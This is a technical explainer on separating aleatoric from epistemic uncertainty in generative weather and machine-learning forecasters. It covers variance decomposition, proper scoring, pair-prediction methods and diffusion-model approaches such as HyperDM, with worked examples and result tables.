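# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in generative forecasting models, and what sampling seeds leave out

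## Three sources of forecast uncertainty and how their variances add

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two categories, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the outcome that remains even for a perfect model given the same inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data, better inputs or a better model could reduce it. The distinction helps forecasters decide whether to seek more information or whether they can only plan for a range of outcomes.

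Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are easy to confuse in generative forecasting models, which give a different answer each time they run. The scatter of those answers is only part of the forecast's uncertainty, because it describes the distribution that one trained network has learned, and both the network and the input it starts from may be wrong.

Classical regression gives one number per input, the average of all the outcomes that could follow it (the conditional mean), while a generative forecaster gives a sample of those outcomes. *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models* (Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function of the input and a random draw, usually Gaussian. Training adjusts the function until its outputs for one input and many draws follow roughly the distribution of the real outcomes. Suppose a storm will pass either north or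 south of a city. The conditional mean puts it over the city, where it will almost certainly not go, while a sampler puts it north in some runs and south in others. A diffusion model is one kind of sampler, which starts from random noise and turns it into a possible outcome through repeated denoising steps. A set of forecasts for the same case is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member.

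"Seed" can mean two different random draws. The sampling seed is the draw made at prediction time, while the trained weights stay fixed. The training seed sets the random initial weights and the order of the training data, so training runs with different seeds produce different networks. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report that the weather model FGN generates a new 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one chip, while training a new network takes 490 chip-days. This difference in compute largely explains why most ensembles vary the sampling seed and few vary the training seed.

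### A border that depends on what is held fixed

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they can look up the answer only for the word.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict its landing better than chance, and even this uncertainty would then count as epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accept this in *Aleatory or epistemic?* and define an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote their remark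 that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and give an example. Two classes of objects overlap when a classifier has one measurement of each object, and the overlap looks like pure chance. A second measurement separates the classes. This removes the aleatoric uncertainty but increases the epistemic uncertainty, because the larger problem needs more data to learn.

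Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on which data are collected. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden bit decides every label at location B and has no influence at location A, while all the training data come from A. No amount of data from A gives any information about B, but a single observation at B reveals the bit. The uncertainty at B is therefore wholly epistemic by the usual information-theoretic measure, but none of it is epistemic by the usual definition, which counts only the part that more training data removes. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both, and concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of collecting data. The construction is artificial, but a weather-forecasting network trained on an archive that lacks some kind of storm is in much the same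 position.

Researchers also disagree about what the two terms measure. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the dichotomy, considers a learner who knows that a probability is either 0 or 1 but not which. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but almost zero if it means how many candidates remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that each term is used for several distinct quantities and argues that the decision at hand should determine which measure to use. For a single-number forecast scored by squared error, that measure is the variance. Most weather ensembles use variance, which is convenient because its parts add.

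### Noise, starting state and model

The meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can shift, so it is safer to name an uncertainty by where it enters the forecast. A weather forecast usually begins from an analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at one time, which forecasting centres make by combining observations with a model. The analysis is a grid of values, and many possible states of the atmosphere fit the same grid but then develop differently. Even a perfect model given that grid could predict only a distribution, because of this noise in the outcome. The values on the grid may also be inaccurate, especially where observations are sparse, which gives starting-state uncertainty. The trained network may also produce the wrong distribution even from a correct state, which is model uncertainty.

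Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide model uncertainty into two parts. The first is the gap between the trained network and the best one its architecture allows, which more data would close. The second is the gap between that best network and the truth, which no amount of data would close without a change of architecture. They use the phrase "model uncertainty" only for the second, but the broader sense, covering both, is more useful for forecasts. Methods that vary the weights of one architecture mainly capture the first gap.

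Authors disagree about how to label uncertainty in the starting state. It looks epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, because more satellites and weather balloons would reduce it, but several weather researchers call it aleatoric. The blog post *Uncertainties in weather and climate modelling* classifies small errors in the starting state as aleatoric and simplifications inside the model as epistemic. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) likewise states that ensembles made by perturbing the input capture only aleatoric uncertainty, which it attributes to the atmosphere's chaos. Chaos seems a weak reason for the label, because a chaotic system magnifies an error in its starting state but does not create the error, and a deterministic system has only one future from a perfectly known start.

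Other papers qualify the aleatoric and epistemic labels or avoid them. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents Pangu-Bayes, a model that perturbs the atmospheric state and samples the network's weights. Its figures label the two uncertainties AU and EU, but its text mostly uses "atmospheric-state" and "learned-model". Alet and colleagues take the analysis as given and treat whatever it fails to capture as aleatoric from the model's perspective. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) calls observation-driven uncertainty "approximately aleatoric", and only relative to a fixed observing system. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning* (van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang, 2024) avoids both labels because nobody can rerun the Earth's weather to see which part of an outcome was chance.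 It instead lists uncertainties in the input, the training and testing data, the weights and the network's imperfect mapping.

None of this changes the variances, but it does mean that readers learn very little from the claim "this ensemble captures aleatoric uncertainty". The ensemble's members may come from sampling outcome noise from one fixed starting state, or from perturbing the starting state of a deterministic network.

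### The predictive integral and the law of total variance

Write x for the input, y for the outcome, D for the training data and M for a model. The forecast that takes model uncertainty into account is an average over models:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, M) p(M | D) dM

In practice, this means drawing a model according to its probability given the training data, then drawing an outcome from that model. Changing the sampling seed repeats only the second draw. To imitate the first, researchers often train several networks independently from different training seeds and combine them in what is called a deep ensemble. Alet and colleagues do this and describe it as an informal approximation to the integral. Van Leeuwen and colleagues object that the trained networks are not equally probable given the data, so weighting them equally is wrong, and that a correct weighting usually gives nearly all the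 weight to one network, which leaves no spread. The scatter among the networks is therefore a rough approximation of model uncertainty, though often the best one that is practical.

The integral also combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so its result doesn't show how much each contributes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. The overall probability of heads is one half whether the coin is certainly fair or every possible bias is equally likely. Single outcomes can't distinguish the two cases, so a method has to keep the models separate or use more than one outcome at a time.

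Keeping the models apart allows an exact split of the variance. Let each model have its own mean and its own variance around that mean. The average squared distance of a model's samples from the overall mean is the model's variance plus the squared distance between its mean and the overall one; the cross term vanishes because deviations from a model's own mean average to zero. Averaging over the models gives the law of total variance:

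total variance = average within-model variance + between-model variance

Applying the law again inside each model brings in the starting state. The within-model variance splits into the average variance from one fixed starting state, which is noise in the outcome as that model represents it, and the variance of the model's mean as the starting state varies. That makes three terms, one for each source:

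total variance = noise in the outcome + starting-state variance + between-model variance

Estimating the terms separately requires a nested ensemble, in which each draw of one random source is combined with several draws of another. The identity is exact for any distributions the forecaster specifies. Hu and colleagues, who use it for Pangu-Bayes, caution that it does not uniquely divide the atmosphere's real uncertainty by cause. The order of nesting also matters, because any interaction between two sources is counted in the inner term.

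For example, three networks trained from different seeds might forecast tomorrow's temperature with means of 10, 12 and 14 degrees, each with a sample variance of 4. The average within-model variance is then 4. The means differ from their average of 12 by −2, 0 and 2, and the squares of these differences sum to 8. Dividing that sum by 2 gives a between-model variance of 4. The divisor is one less than the number of networks because the average is calculated from the same three means. Adding the within-model and between-model variances gives a total variance of 8.

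Sampling only the network with mean 10 gives a variance that converges on 4, half of the total, however many members are drawn. The other half comes from differences between networks, which more sampling seeds cannot capture. The gap looks smaller in degrees because standard deviations do not add; the single network's is 2 and the total is about 2.8. Pooling many members from all three networks and computing one variance still underestimates the total, giving about 6.7, because it divides the sum of squared deviations of the network means, 8, by 3 instead of 2. The between-model variance is also hard to estimate from so few networks. If network means are normally distributed, an estimate from three networks has a standard error as large as the true value, and with eight networks the standard error is still about half the true value.

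A second error works in the opposite direction, because sampling noise inflates the estimate of between-model variance. In practice the means 10, 12 and 14 are averages over a limited number of samples, so they would differ a little even if the networks agreed perfectly. With N samples per network, each mean has a sampling error whose variance is the within-model variance divided by N. The naive between-model estimate includes this error. If the true between-model variance, the within-model variance and N are all 4, the naive estimate averages 4 + 4/4 = 5.

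The remedy is to subtract the within-model variance divided by N. Almeida and colleagues do this in their nested ensemble of seven outer draws with seven inner draws each, and set any negative result to zero. Hu and colleagues use eight sampled networks with six state perturbations each and do not make the subtraction. They present their figures as Monte Carlo approximations. If the perturbations are drawn separately for each network, as their notation indicates, the model term is on average too large by a sixth of the state term. This excess matters little where the networks differ a great deal, but it could account for most of the apparent model uncertainty where they hardly differ.

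### Scoring a distribution against one outcome

All of these variances come from the models. Whether they are the right size is a question for observations, and for any one forecast there is only a single observation. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let the step function 1(z ≥ y) be 0 below the observed value y and 1 from there on. Then

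CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1(z ≥ y))² dz

A lower score is better, and for a forecast of a single value the score equals the absolute error. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance of the members from the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Subtracting the second term keeps the score from penalizing an ensemble merely for being wide.

With few members, the ordinary formula subtracts too little for the ensemble's spread, because it averages over pairs that include each member with itself, at distance zero. The fair CRPS leaves those pairs out. Take two members at 10 and 14 and an observation of 12. The average distance to the observation is 2. The ordinary formula subtracts 1 and gives a score of 1, while the fair one subtracts 2 and gives 0. That 0 is too generous for this single case, but averaged over many draws, the fair version recovers the score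 of the underlying distribution. This matters for training, where ensembles are tiny. Alet and colleagues train with two members at a time, but they evaluate with the ordinary version because an ensemble drawn from several networks violates assumptions behind the fair one.

The spread–skill ratio checks only the width of the forecast distribution. It divides the ensemble's spread by the typical error of the ensemble mean, both taken over many forecasts. In a well-calibrated ensemble the real outcome behaves like one more member, so the ratio should be close to 1 (small ensembles need a minor correction). A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 means it is underconfident. For example, the network described earlier predicts a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. If the true distribution has mean 12 and variance 4, the average squared error of the network's mean is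 8, with 4 from noise and 4 from the misplaced mean. The typical error is then about 2.8 and the spread is 2, so the ratio is about 0.7.

A ratio of 1 does not identify the source of the spread. Almeida and colleagues observe that developers can tune an ensemble with a single source of noise until its total spread is calibrated, and still not know whether the uncertainty comes from the observations or the network. In the example, increasing the noise variance to 8 would correct the ratio but leave the mean at 10.

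### What training on a proper score achieves

A score is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity, and a short calculation shows why. If G is the true cumulative distribution, the expected score of a forecast F is

∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

The integral that contains only G comes from noise in the outcome, and the forecaster cannot change it. The integral containing F is zero only when F equals G. A sampler that collapses onto the mean or spreads too far therefore gets a worse score, so training on the score pushes the network towards the true conditional distribution of outcomes given the input.

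Standard diffusion models have the same target, but they minimise a squared error at each denoising step and so learn only the average of the noise to remove. This recovers the data distribution over very many small steps. The approximation may fail when there are few steps, so Kneissl and colleagues replace the squared error with a strictly proper score at every step.

The guarantee concerns the expected score, but training can only use the average score over a finite archive. A weather archive contains each atmospheric state once, followed by one outcome, so the network has to estimate the distribution of outcomes for any given state from similar states. Many sets of weights do this about equally well on the archive but give different forecasts for a new case, and the training seed partly determines which set a run ends up with. Almeida and colleagues note that minimising CRPS rewards calibration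 but does not enforce it.

The samples can't reveal the remaining gap. Draws from the network with mean 10 look exactly as they would if 10 were correct, and taking more of them only estimates that network's distribution more precisely. The variance can be wrong as well as the mean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses that, with finite data, a model's average within-model uncertainty is only an estimate of the irreducible uncertainty and can be highly inaccurate. For example, a network that has overfitted its archive may produce samples with a variance of 2 where the true noise has a variance of 4, and the sample variance will still be close to 2 after a million sampling seeds.

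## Predicting two outcomes instead of one

Even when a network has learned all it can from its archive, the spread of its samples may reflect epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance, and nothing in the input shows which. A model trained on single flips of many such coins should predict a 50% chance of heads for both, so its samples for the two coins look identical.

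Flipping the same coin twice distinguishes the two cases. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the covariance of the flips is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 0.25, so its covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The other coin lands heads twice with probability 0.5, so its covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A single flip has variance 0.25 in both cases, and the covariance is the epistemic part of that variance. The uncertainty is therefore entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the other. For a coin that is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of heads, the covariance is 0.09 and the remaining 0.16 of the variance is noise.

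The general rule takes one line. If a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, its flips are independent once p is fixed, so

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[p²] − E[p]² = Var(p)

Across all the coins that the model cannot tell apart, the covariance between two flips of the same coin equals the variance of the true probability. Drawing two samples from an ordinary model does not reveal this variance, because separate sampling seeds are independent and two samples for one input have zero covariance whichever coin it is. The model has to learn how flips of one coin are related from the training data.

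### Training on pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. The method uses two independent responses to each input, such as labels from two annotators. The model learns to predict the first response from the input, and the second from the input together with the first. The loss is the standard negative log-probability of the pair. If the first response carries information that the model did not get from the input, using it lowers the loss. The paper calls this cheating, by analogy with a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer, which would not help an expert who already knew the material.

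At prediction time there is no real response to peek at, so the model generates a response y and scores it twice, once from the input x alone and once with y supplied as if it were a real first response. The estimate of epistemic variance is

V(y | x) = p(y | x) × (p(y | y, x) − p(y | x))

For heads, the fair coin gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and the other coin gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the same values as before. For text, where any exact wording is improbable, the ratio p(y | x) / p(y | y, x) is more useful. It equals 1 when peeking makes no difference and falls towards 0 as peeking helps more.

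### The theorem and its assumptions

A model is calibrated if its prediction for each input equals the true distribution averaged over all the inputs it does not distinguish from that input. A prediction of 50% is therefore calibrated for the coin with two identical sides, although it is wrong for every such coin. By the central theorem, if a model is calibrated at predicting pairs, its covariance equals the true covariance of the outcome probabilities within each group of undistinguished inputs. The converse also holds, so a model that learns to predict pairs well is also learning the size of its own error, and vice versa.

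The theorem requires two independent draws from the true distribution for exactly the same input, as well as calibrated pair predictions, which training encourages but does not ensure. It assumes nothing about the shape of the true distribution or the network's architecture. Ensembles and Bayesian methods are more vulnerable when the network cannot fit the true distribution. Johnson and colleagues show this on a synthetic problem whose true probabilities vary rapidly in one region. An ensemble gave a confident wrong answer there despite plentiful data, because none of its members could fit that region.

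The theorem's guarantee holds on average over inputs. If a model predicts 50% for a set of coins and V is at most 0.0005, then at least 95% of those coins have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%, but any particular coin could fall outside that range.

For yes-or-no outcomes, held-out pairs can replace the assumption of calibration. Let q be the predicted probability and p the true one. The squared error of a single outcome, (y − q)², averages (p − q)² + p(1 − p), which combines the squared gap between q and p with noise. With two independent outcomes for the same input, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages exactly (p − q)², so it can be used to estimate the squared gap without observing p. The paper's procedure compares these products with the model's variance estimates and rescales its confidence intervals accordingly. The intervals are valid for new inputs from the same population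 as the held-out ones.

### Images, digits of π and a frozen lake

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people assigned each photograph to one of ten classes. With so many labels per image, the experimenters can treat the shares of votes as the true probabilities and check an uncertainty estimate directly. They pretrained every model on a related set with three labels per image, then used half of CIFAR-10H for training and validation and the other half for testing. The baselines received the same pairs of labels as separate examples. In a harder version, the experimenters added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

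For each method, the table shows the average estimate of its epistemic variance and the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over classes. These two values should match.

| Method | Estimate | Actual error | Estimate, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating all variance as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
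| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities, Epinet feeds a random index into an added network, and SNGP approximates a Gaussian process in the last layer. The ensemble's result matters most for forecasting. Its error nearly tripled on the harder task while the disagreement between its members stayed at 0.014, so retraining from new seeds did not reveal the increase. Pair prediction with SNGP tracked the change closely and was as accurate as the ensemble on the original task, at 94.9%. The pair models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which the experimenters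 discouraged with a small penalty. The test images also came from the same population as the training images, the setting in which the theorem is most likely to hold.

In the language experiment, a transformer with 19 million parameters answered questions about individual digits of π. The training responses were true statements chosen at random, such as the digit's name, its spelling or whether it is even. Early digits appeared more often than late ones, so the model learned some and not others. For digit 2506, which it had not learned, it gave a probability of about 2.5% to the statement that the digit is even and about 0.2% to a particular sentence spelling out "seven". These probabilities reflect both the model's ignorance of the digit and the number of ways to phrase an answer. The ratios were 0.53 and 0.09, close to the 1/2 chance that a random digit is even and the 1/10 chance that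 it is seven.

A further theorem caps the share of impossible responses at 1 minus the average ratio. This limit mostly held across 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. Some ratios exceeded 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model, and those of a few malformed statements reached about 10,000. The experimenters therefore filtered responses by how far their ratios were from 1 in either direction. This kept more responses than filtering by probability or by agreement among repeated samples, with a similar or lower rate of false statements.

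In the navigation task, a transformer with 85 million parameters imitated experts crossing a grid with a frozen lake that had an unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model's input showed it only half the time. Plain imitation would cross the lake at random when the patch was hidden. With a filter that accepted only ratios within 0.05 of 1, the model kept to paths around the lake in those cases and still took the shortcut when the patch was visible. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, with example paths but no failure rates.

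The location of the unsafe patch counted as epistemic because the two demonstrations in each training pair shared the same patch. If each demonstration had used a new location, the same filter would have treated the location as noise. Pair prediction therefore separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by counting as epistemic any information that the two responses share and the model lacks.

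### Hedging inside the samples

Variance within one model can come from ignorance as well as from noise in the outcome. For the coin with two identical sides, one network's samples have a variance of 0.25, all of it from ignorance. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent for continuous quantities such as temperature. The variance of a calibrated model's forecast is the average true noise plus the variance of the true means among the inputs the model does not distinguish.

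A weather model that sends a storm north in half its runs and south in the other half may have learned that the storm is unpredictable, or it may have failed to use some feature of the input that determines the storm's path. In the second case, some of the spread in its samples comes from the model's ignorance, but the samples don't show how much. Retraining may not reveal this either. If three trained networks all predict 50%, the variance between them is zero, so the usual decomposition counts all of their ignorance as noise, even if the total spread is correct.

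### Why single outcomes cannot reward honesty

An obvious alternative is to have the network output its own epistemic uncertainty and to train that output with a suitable loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no suitable loss exists when each input has one outcome. The core of the problem shows up with the coins. Suppose the learner reports a belief Q about the probability of heads and pays a loss L(Q, y) after one flip. If its actual belief gives heads an average probability m, the expected loss is

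m L(Q, heads) + (1 − m) L(Q, tails)

The expected loss depends on the coin only through m, which is 0.5 for both coins. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for either coin, so no loss can make an honest report the unique best choice for both. CRPS and other proper scores work because they require only a forecast of the outcome's distribution. Predicting two flips changes the calculation, since the chance of two heads is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other.

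Bengs and colleagues also state theorems that rule out losses under which an honest report only ties for best. They call the theorems' conditions "not entirely exhaustive", and one of them looks too broad. For two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction satisfies that condition, yet an honest report minimises this loss, tied with every other belief that has the same mean. The practical conclusion still holds, because a tie gives a learner no reason to report its uncertainty.

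The same three researchers found in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that existing losses of this kind push a learner to report more or less confidence than it should, and that the reported uncertainty does not shrink with more data. Evidential deep learning, whose uncertainty estimates matched its actual error worst in the table, uses such a loss. The researchers conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior. That holds for ordinary datasets, but pair prediction avoids the need for a prior by changing the data.

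### More labels and later corrections

Two outcomes determine the mean and variance of the unknown probability, but not the rest of its distribution. A coin whose p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 gives the same statistics for pairs of flips as a coin that is fair 64% of the time and otherwise equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Telling them apart takes four flips of each coin. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) develops the general case. In the paper, a model is higher-order calibrated if the mixture of distributions it predicts matches the mixture of true distributions among the inputs it does not distinguish. With k independent labels per input, a model can learn the first k moments of that mixture, and its distance from full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough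 to measure uncertainty by variance, but measuring it by entropy takes more.

Their method can also start from an ordinary classifier. They trained one on single labels, sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by its predictions, and used half the images to learn how the labels varied within each group. On the other half, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k grew, with a clear gain beyond k = 2. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects that were tightly cropped or at odd angles but that people still recognised easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurred or ambiguous. When there are many classes, the number of examples the method needs can grow exponentially with k.

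Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, correct an existing ensemble in a similar way. They add a little noise to its mean and variance, then use pairs of labels to learn how those two numbers relate to the true probabilities. In one synthetic test, 20 networks trained on the same 24 examples differed only in their initial weights. Their disagreement had a correlation of 0.10 with the true epistemic variance. After correction with 20,000 labelled pairs, the correlation was 0.74, and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. The experimenters undertrained the ensemble on purpose, which left unusual room for improvement, but the test shows that the uncorrected spread across training seeds can be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

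A check that uses only one label per input is much weaker. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes that among inputs with the same reported belief, outcomes should occur as often as the mean of that belief predicts. Hoarau proves that in a model with this property, the spread of the belief gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. A model that reported great doubt about the fair coin and none about the other would pass this check.

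Work on language models extends the idea to longer series of answers. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that unlimited further answers from the same source would remove, as when a teacher learns a student's habits from many test questions. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) appends a model's earlier answers to the prompt and measures how much new answers depend on them. The theorem does not cover this method because it does not involve training on independent pairs.

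### One outcome per atmospheric state

Foglia and colleagues come closest to weather forecasting, because they predict continuous physical quantities. They took their pairs from long recordings. In a wind tunnel, they measured the forces on a wing for ten seconds at each setting and drew two separate sets of instants from each recording. When they tested the model at a wind speed below any in training, the average covariance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0117, although with a spread of 0.0098 over five runs. For drone noise, they cut each recording in half. Covariance rose by 139% on two-bladed rotors when the training rotors had three to five blades, and by 49% on three-bladed rotors when training included rotors with fewer blades and rotors with more. It is sensible that the rise was larger outside the training range, but the theorem assumes calibration, so its guarantee does not extend to such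 unfamiliar inputs.

Splitting a recording into parts works only if conditions stay the same throughout. The atmosphere keeps changing, and no archive contains the same global state twice. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for medical outcomes, which happen once per patient, and consider it inherent in the task.

The available substitutes for a second observed outcome all change what the covariance measures. Copying the one observed outcome into both places makes the covariance equal to the total variance, as Foglia and colleagues prove, so all uncertainty appears epistemic. Pairing the outcomes of two similar atmospheric states errs in the other direction, because any difference between the states that the network misses is counted as aleatoric. A conventional weather model with random components could supply genuine pairs if it were run twice from the same state, but the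 covariance from a network trained on them would measure uncertainty about that weather model and would not reflect errors in the model's physics.

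## HyperDM and FLARE: diffusion models with uncertain weights

Researchers who have no paired outcomes usually go back to the predictive integral and vary the network's weights. Much of this work on diffusion models uses small problems, such as a sine curve or a grid of dots, where the experimenters know the true noise. They can therefore check whether an uncertainty estimate is the right size as well as whether it changes in the right direction.

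### How a diffusion model makes a sample

Training starts from a real outcome x₀, such as tomorrow's temperature map, and adds Gaussian noise to it in T small steps. A noise schedule β₁, …, β_T, which the designer chooses in advance, sets how much noise each step adds. After t steps the map has become

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, α_t = 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of α₁ to α_t. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_T is nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t, the step number and, in a forecasting model, the input (today's map). It learns to predict ε by minimising the squared error.

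To make a forecast, the sampler runs the process backwards. It draws x_T from a standard Gaussian and then repeats the step

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t − b_t ε̂_t + η_t

Here ε̂_t is the network's prediction of the noise, and a_t = 1/√α_t. The last term, η_t, is fresh Gaussian noise with variance β̃_t. The schedule determines a_t, b_t and β̃_t. After T steps, x₀ is the forecast.

The sampling seed therefore determines both the starting noise x_T and the per-step noise η_t. The DDPM sampler uses both, while DDIM usually leaves out η_t and adjusts b_t, so the starting noise alone determines the sample. Kneissl and colleagues describe a setting that ranges from 0 for DDIM to 1 for DDPM.

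With an accurate network and enough steps, DDIM and DDPM produce the same distribution of forecasts. Suppose the true outcomes are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. DDIM turns a starting draw z into approximately μ + s z, so its forecasts have variance s² even though it adds no noise at any step. DDPM reaches the same variance by adding new noise during sampling.

In *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Shu and Barati Farimani (2024) interpret this spread as uncertainty about the network itself, for three diffusion models of physical simulations. They write the forecast as an average over intermediate denoising states, whereas the predictive integral averages over models. All of those states come from one network, so the average doesn't include alternative weights. Even so, they found that the variance of the samples correlated strongly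 with the error of their mean. Averaging the samples also reduced the relative error, from 0.119 to 0.099 for one model and from 0.552 to 0.397 for another.

The correlation makes sense for their targets, which they treat as fully determined by the input. If only one answer is right, a perfect model would show no spread, so any spread comes from the model's imperfections. This does not hold for weather forecasts, where part of the spread comes from noise in the outcome.

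### Retraining a small part of the network

The direct way to vary the weights is to train several diffusion models, but this takes a lot of compute. Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, cite a training time of 35 days on one V100 processor for a standard image model. Their method, DECU, retrains only the layer that encodes the class label, such as "grey fox", and keeps the rest of a pretrained network fixed. This cuts the trained parameters from 456 million to 512 thousand. DECU trains five copies of this layer, each with its own random starting weights and its own selection of training images.

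In DECU, one member denoises an image up to a chosen step. All five members then predict the next step from that image, and the distance between their predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. The training set contained 100 classes with one image per member, 100 with ten, 100 with a hundred, and 700 with all 1,300 available images. Average uncertainty was higher for the classes with fewer images, as it should be. But the members share almost all of their weights, so DECU measures uncertainty about what images with a given label look like and misses any error in the shared denoiser.

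### HyperDM: a network that generates weights

Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, vary all the weights of a diffusion model with little extra training compute. Their method, HyperDM, adds a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns eight random numbers into a complete set of weights for the diffusion model. Each training step draws new random numbers, generates the weights, measures the usual denoising error and adjusts only the hypernetwork.

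At prediction time, the user draws M sets of weights and generates N samples with each. HyperDM uses the law of total variance to split the ensemble's variance into a within-model term, which it treats as aleatoric, and a between-model term, which it treats as epistemic.

Nothing in the training loss rewards variety among the generated weights, which is a weakness of the method. Chan and colleagues argue that the weights do not collapse to a single set because many different sets fit the data about equally well. That allows variety but does not produce it, since a hypernetwork that ignored its random input and always returned the best set would have a loss at least as low. How much the weight sets differ therefore depends on how training started and where it stopped, and is not guaranteed to match the uncertainty that remains given the data.

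### The sine-curve test

The main check of HyperDM uses points on a sine curve with added Gaussian noise. Chan and colleagues trained it on four datasets of 500 points that differed only in noise variance, then drew 10 sets of weights and 10,000 samples from each. For true variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, the aleatoric estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64. The estimate is close for the noisiest dataset, but about twice the true variance for the least noisy one and roughly 30% too high at 0.16, though Chan and colleagues call the results a close match.

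The test of epistemic uncertainty used a fixed noise variance of 0.01 and training sets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 points. The estimate fell from 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ with 100 points to 2.20 × 10⁻⁵, 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ and then 1.83 × 10⁻⁶ with 800. There is no true value to compare these estimates with, so the test checks only that they decrease as the training set grows.

The last estimate means little, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. HyperDM does not subtract the sampling error of the ten means. With a noise variance of 0.01 and 10,000 samples per mean, that error adds about 0.01/10,000 = 1 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimate, which could be more than half of the last one. With HyperDM's own noise estimate of 0.02 from the earlier test, the error would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, enough to account for the whole of the last estimate. The first three estimates are well above both error values, so the decline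 itself is real.

Their size is a bigger problem. The paper also reports the accuracy of the mean forecast as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels that rises as the squared error falls. The table below converts these ratios to mean squared errors, assuming a peak of 1, the height of the sine curve. It includes a Bayesian neural network that Chan and colleagues trained on the same data as a baseline. This network learns a distribution for each weight, and its loss has a separate term for that distribution.

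| Training points | HyperDM: epistemic estimate | HyperDM: squared error | Bayesian network: epistemic estimate | Bayesian network: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00019 | 0.142 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.00002 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| 400 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
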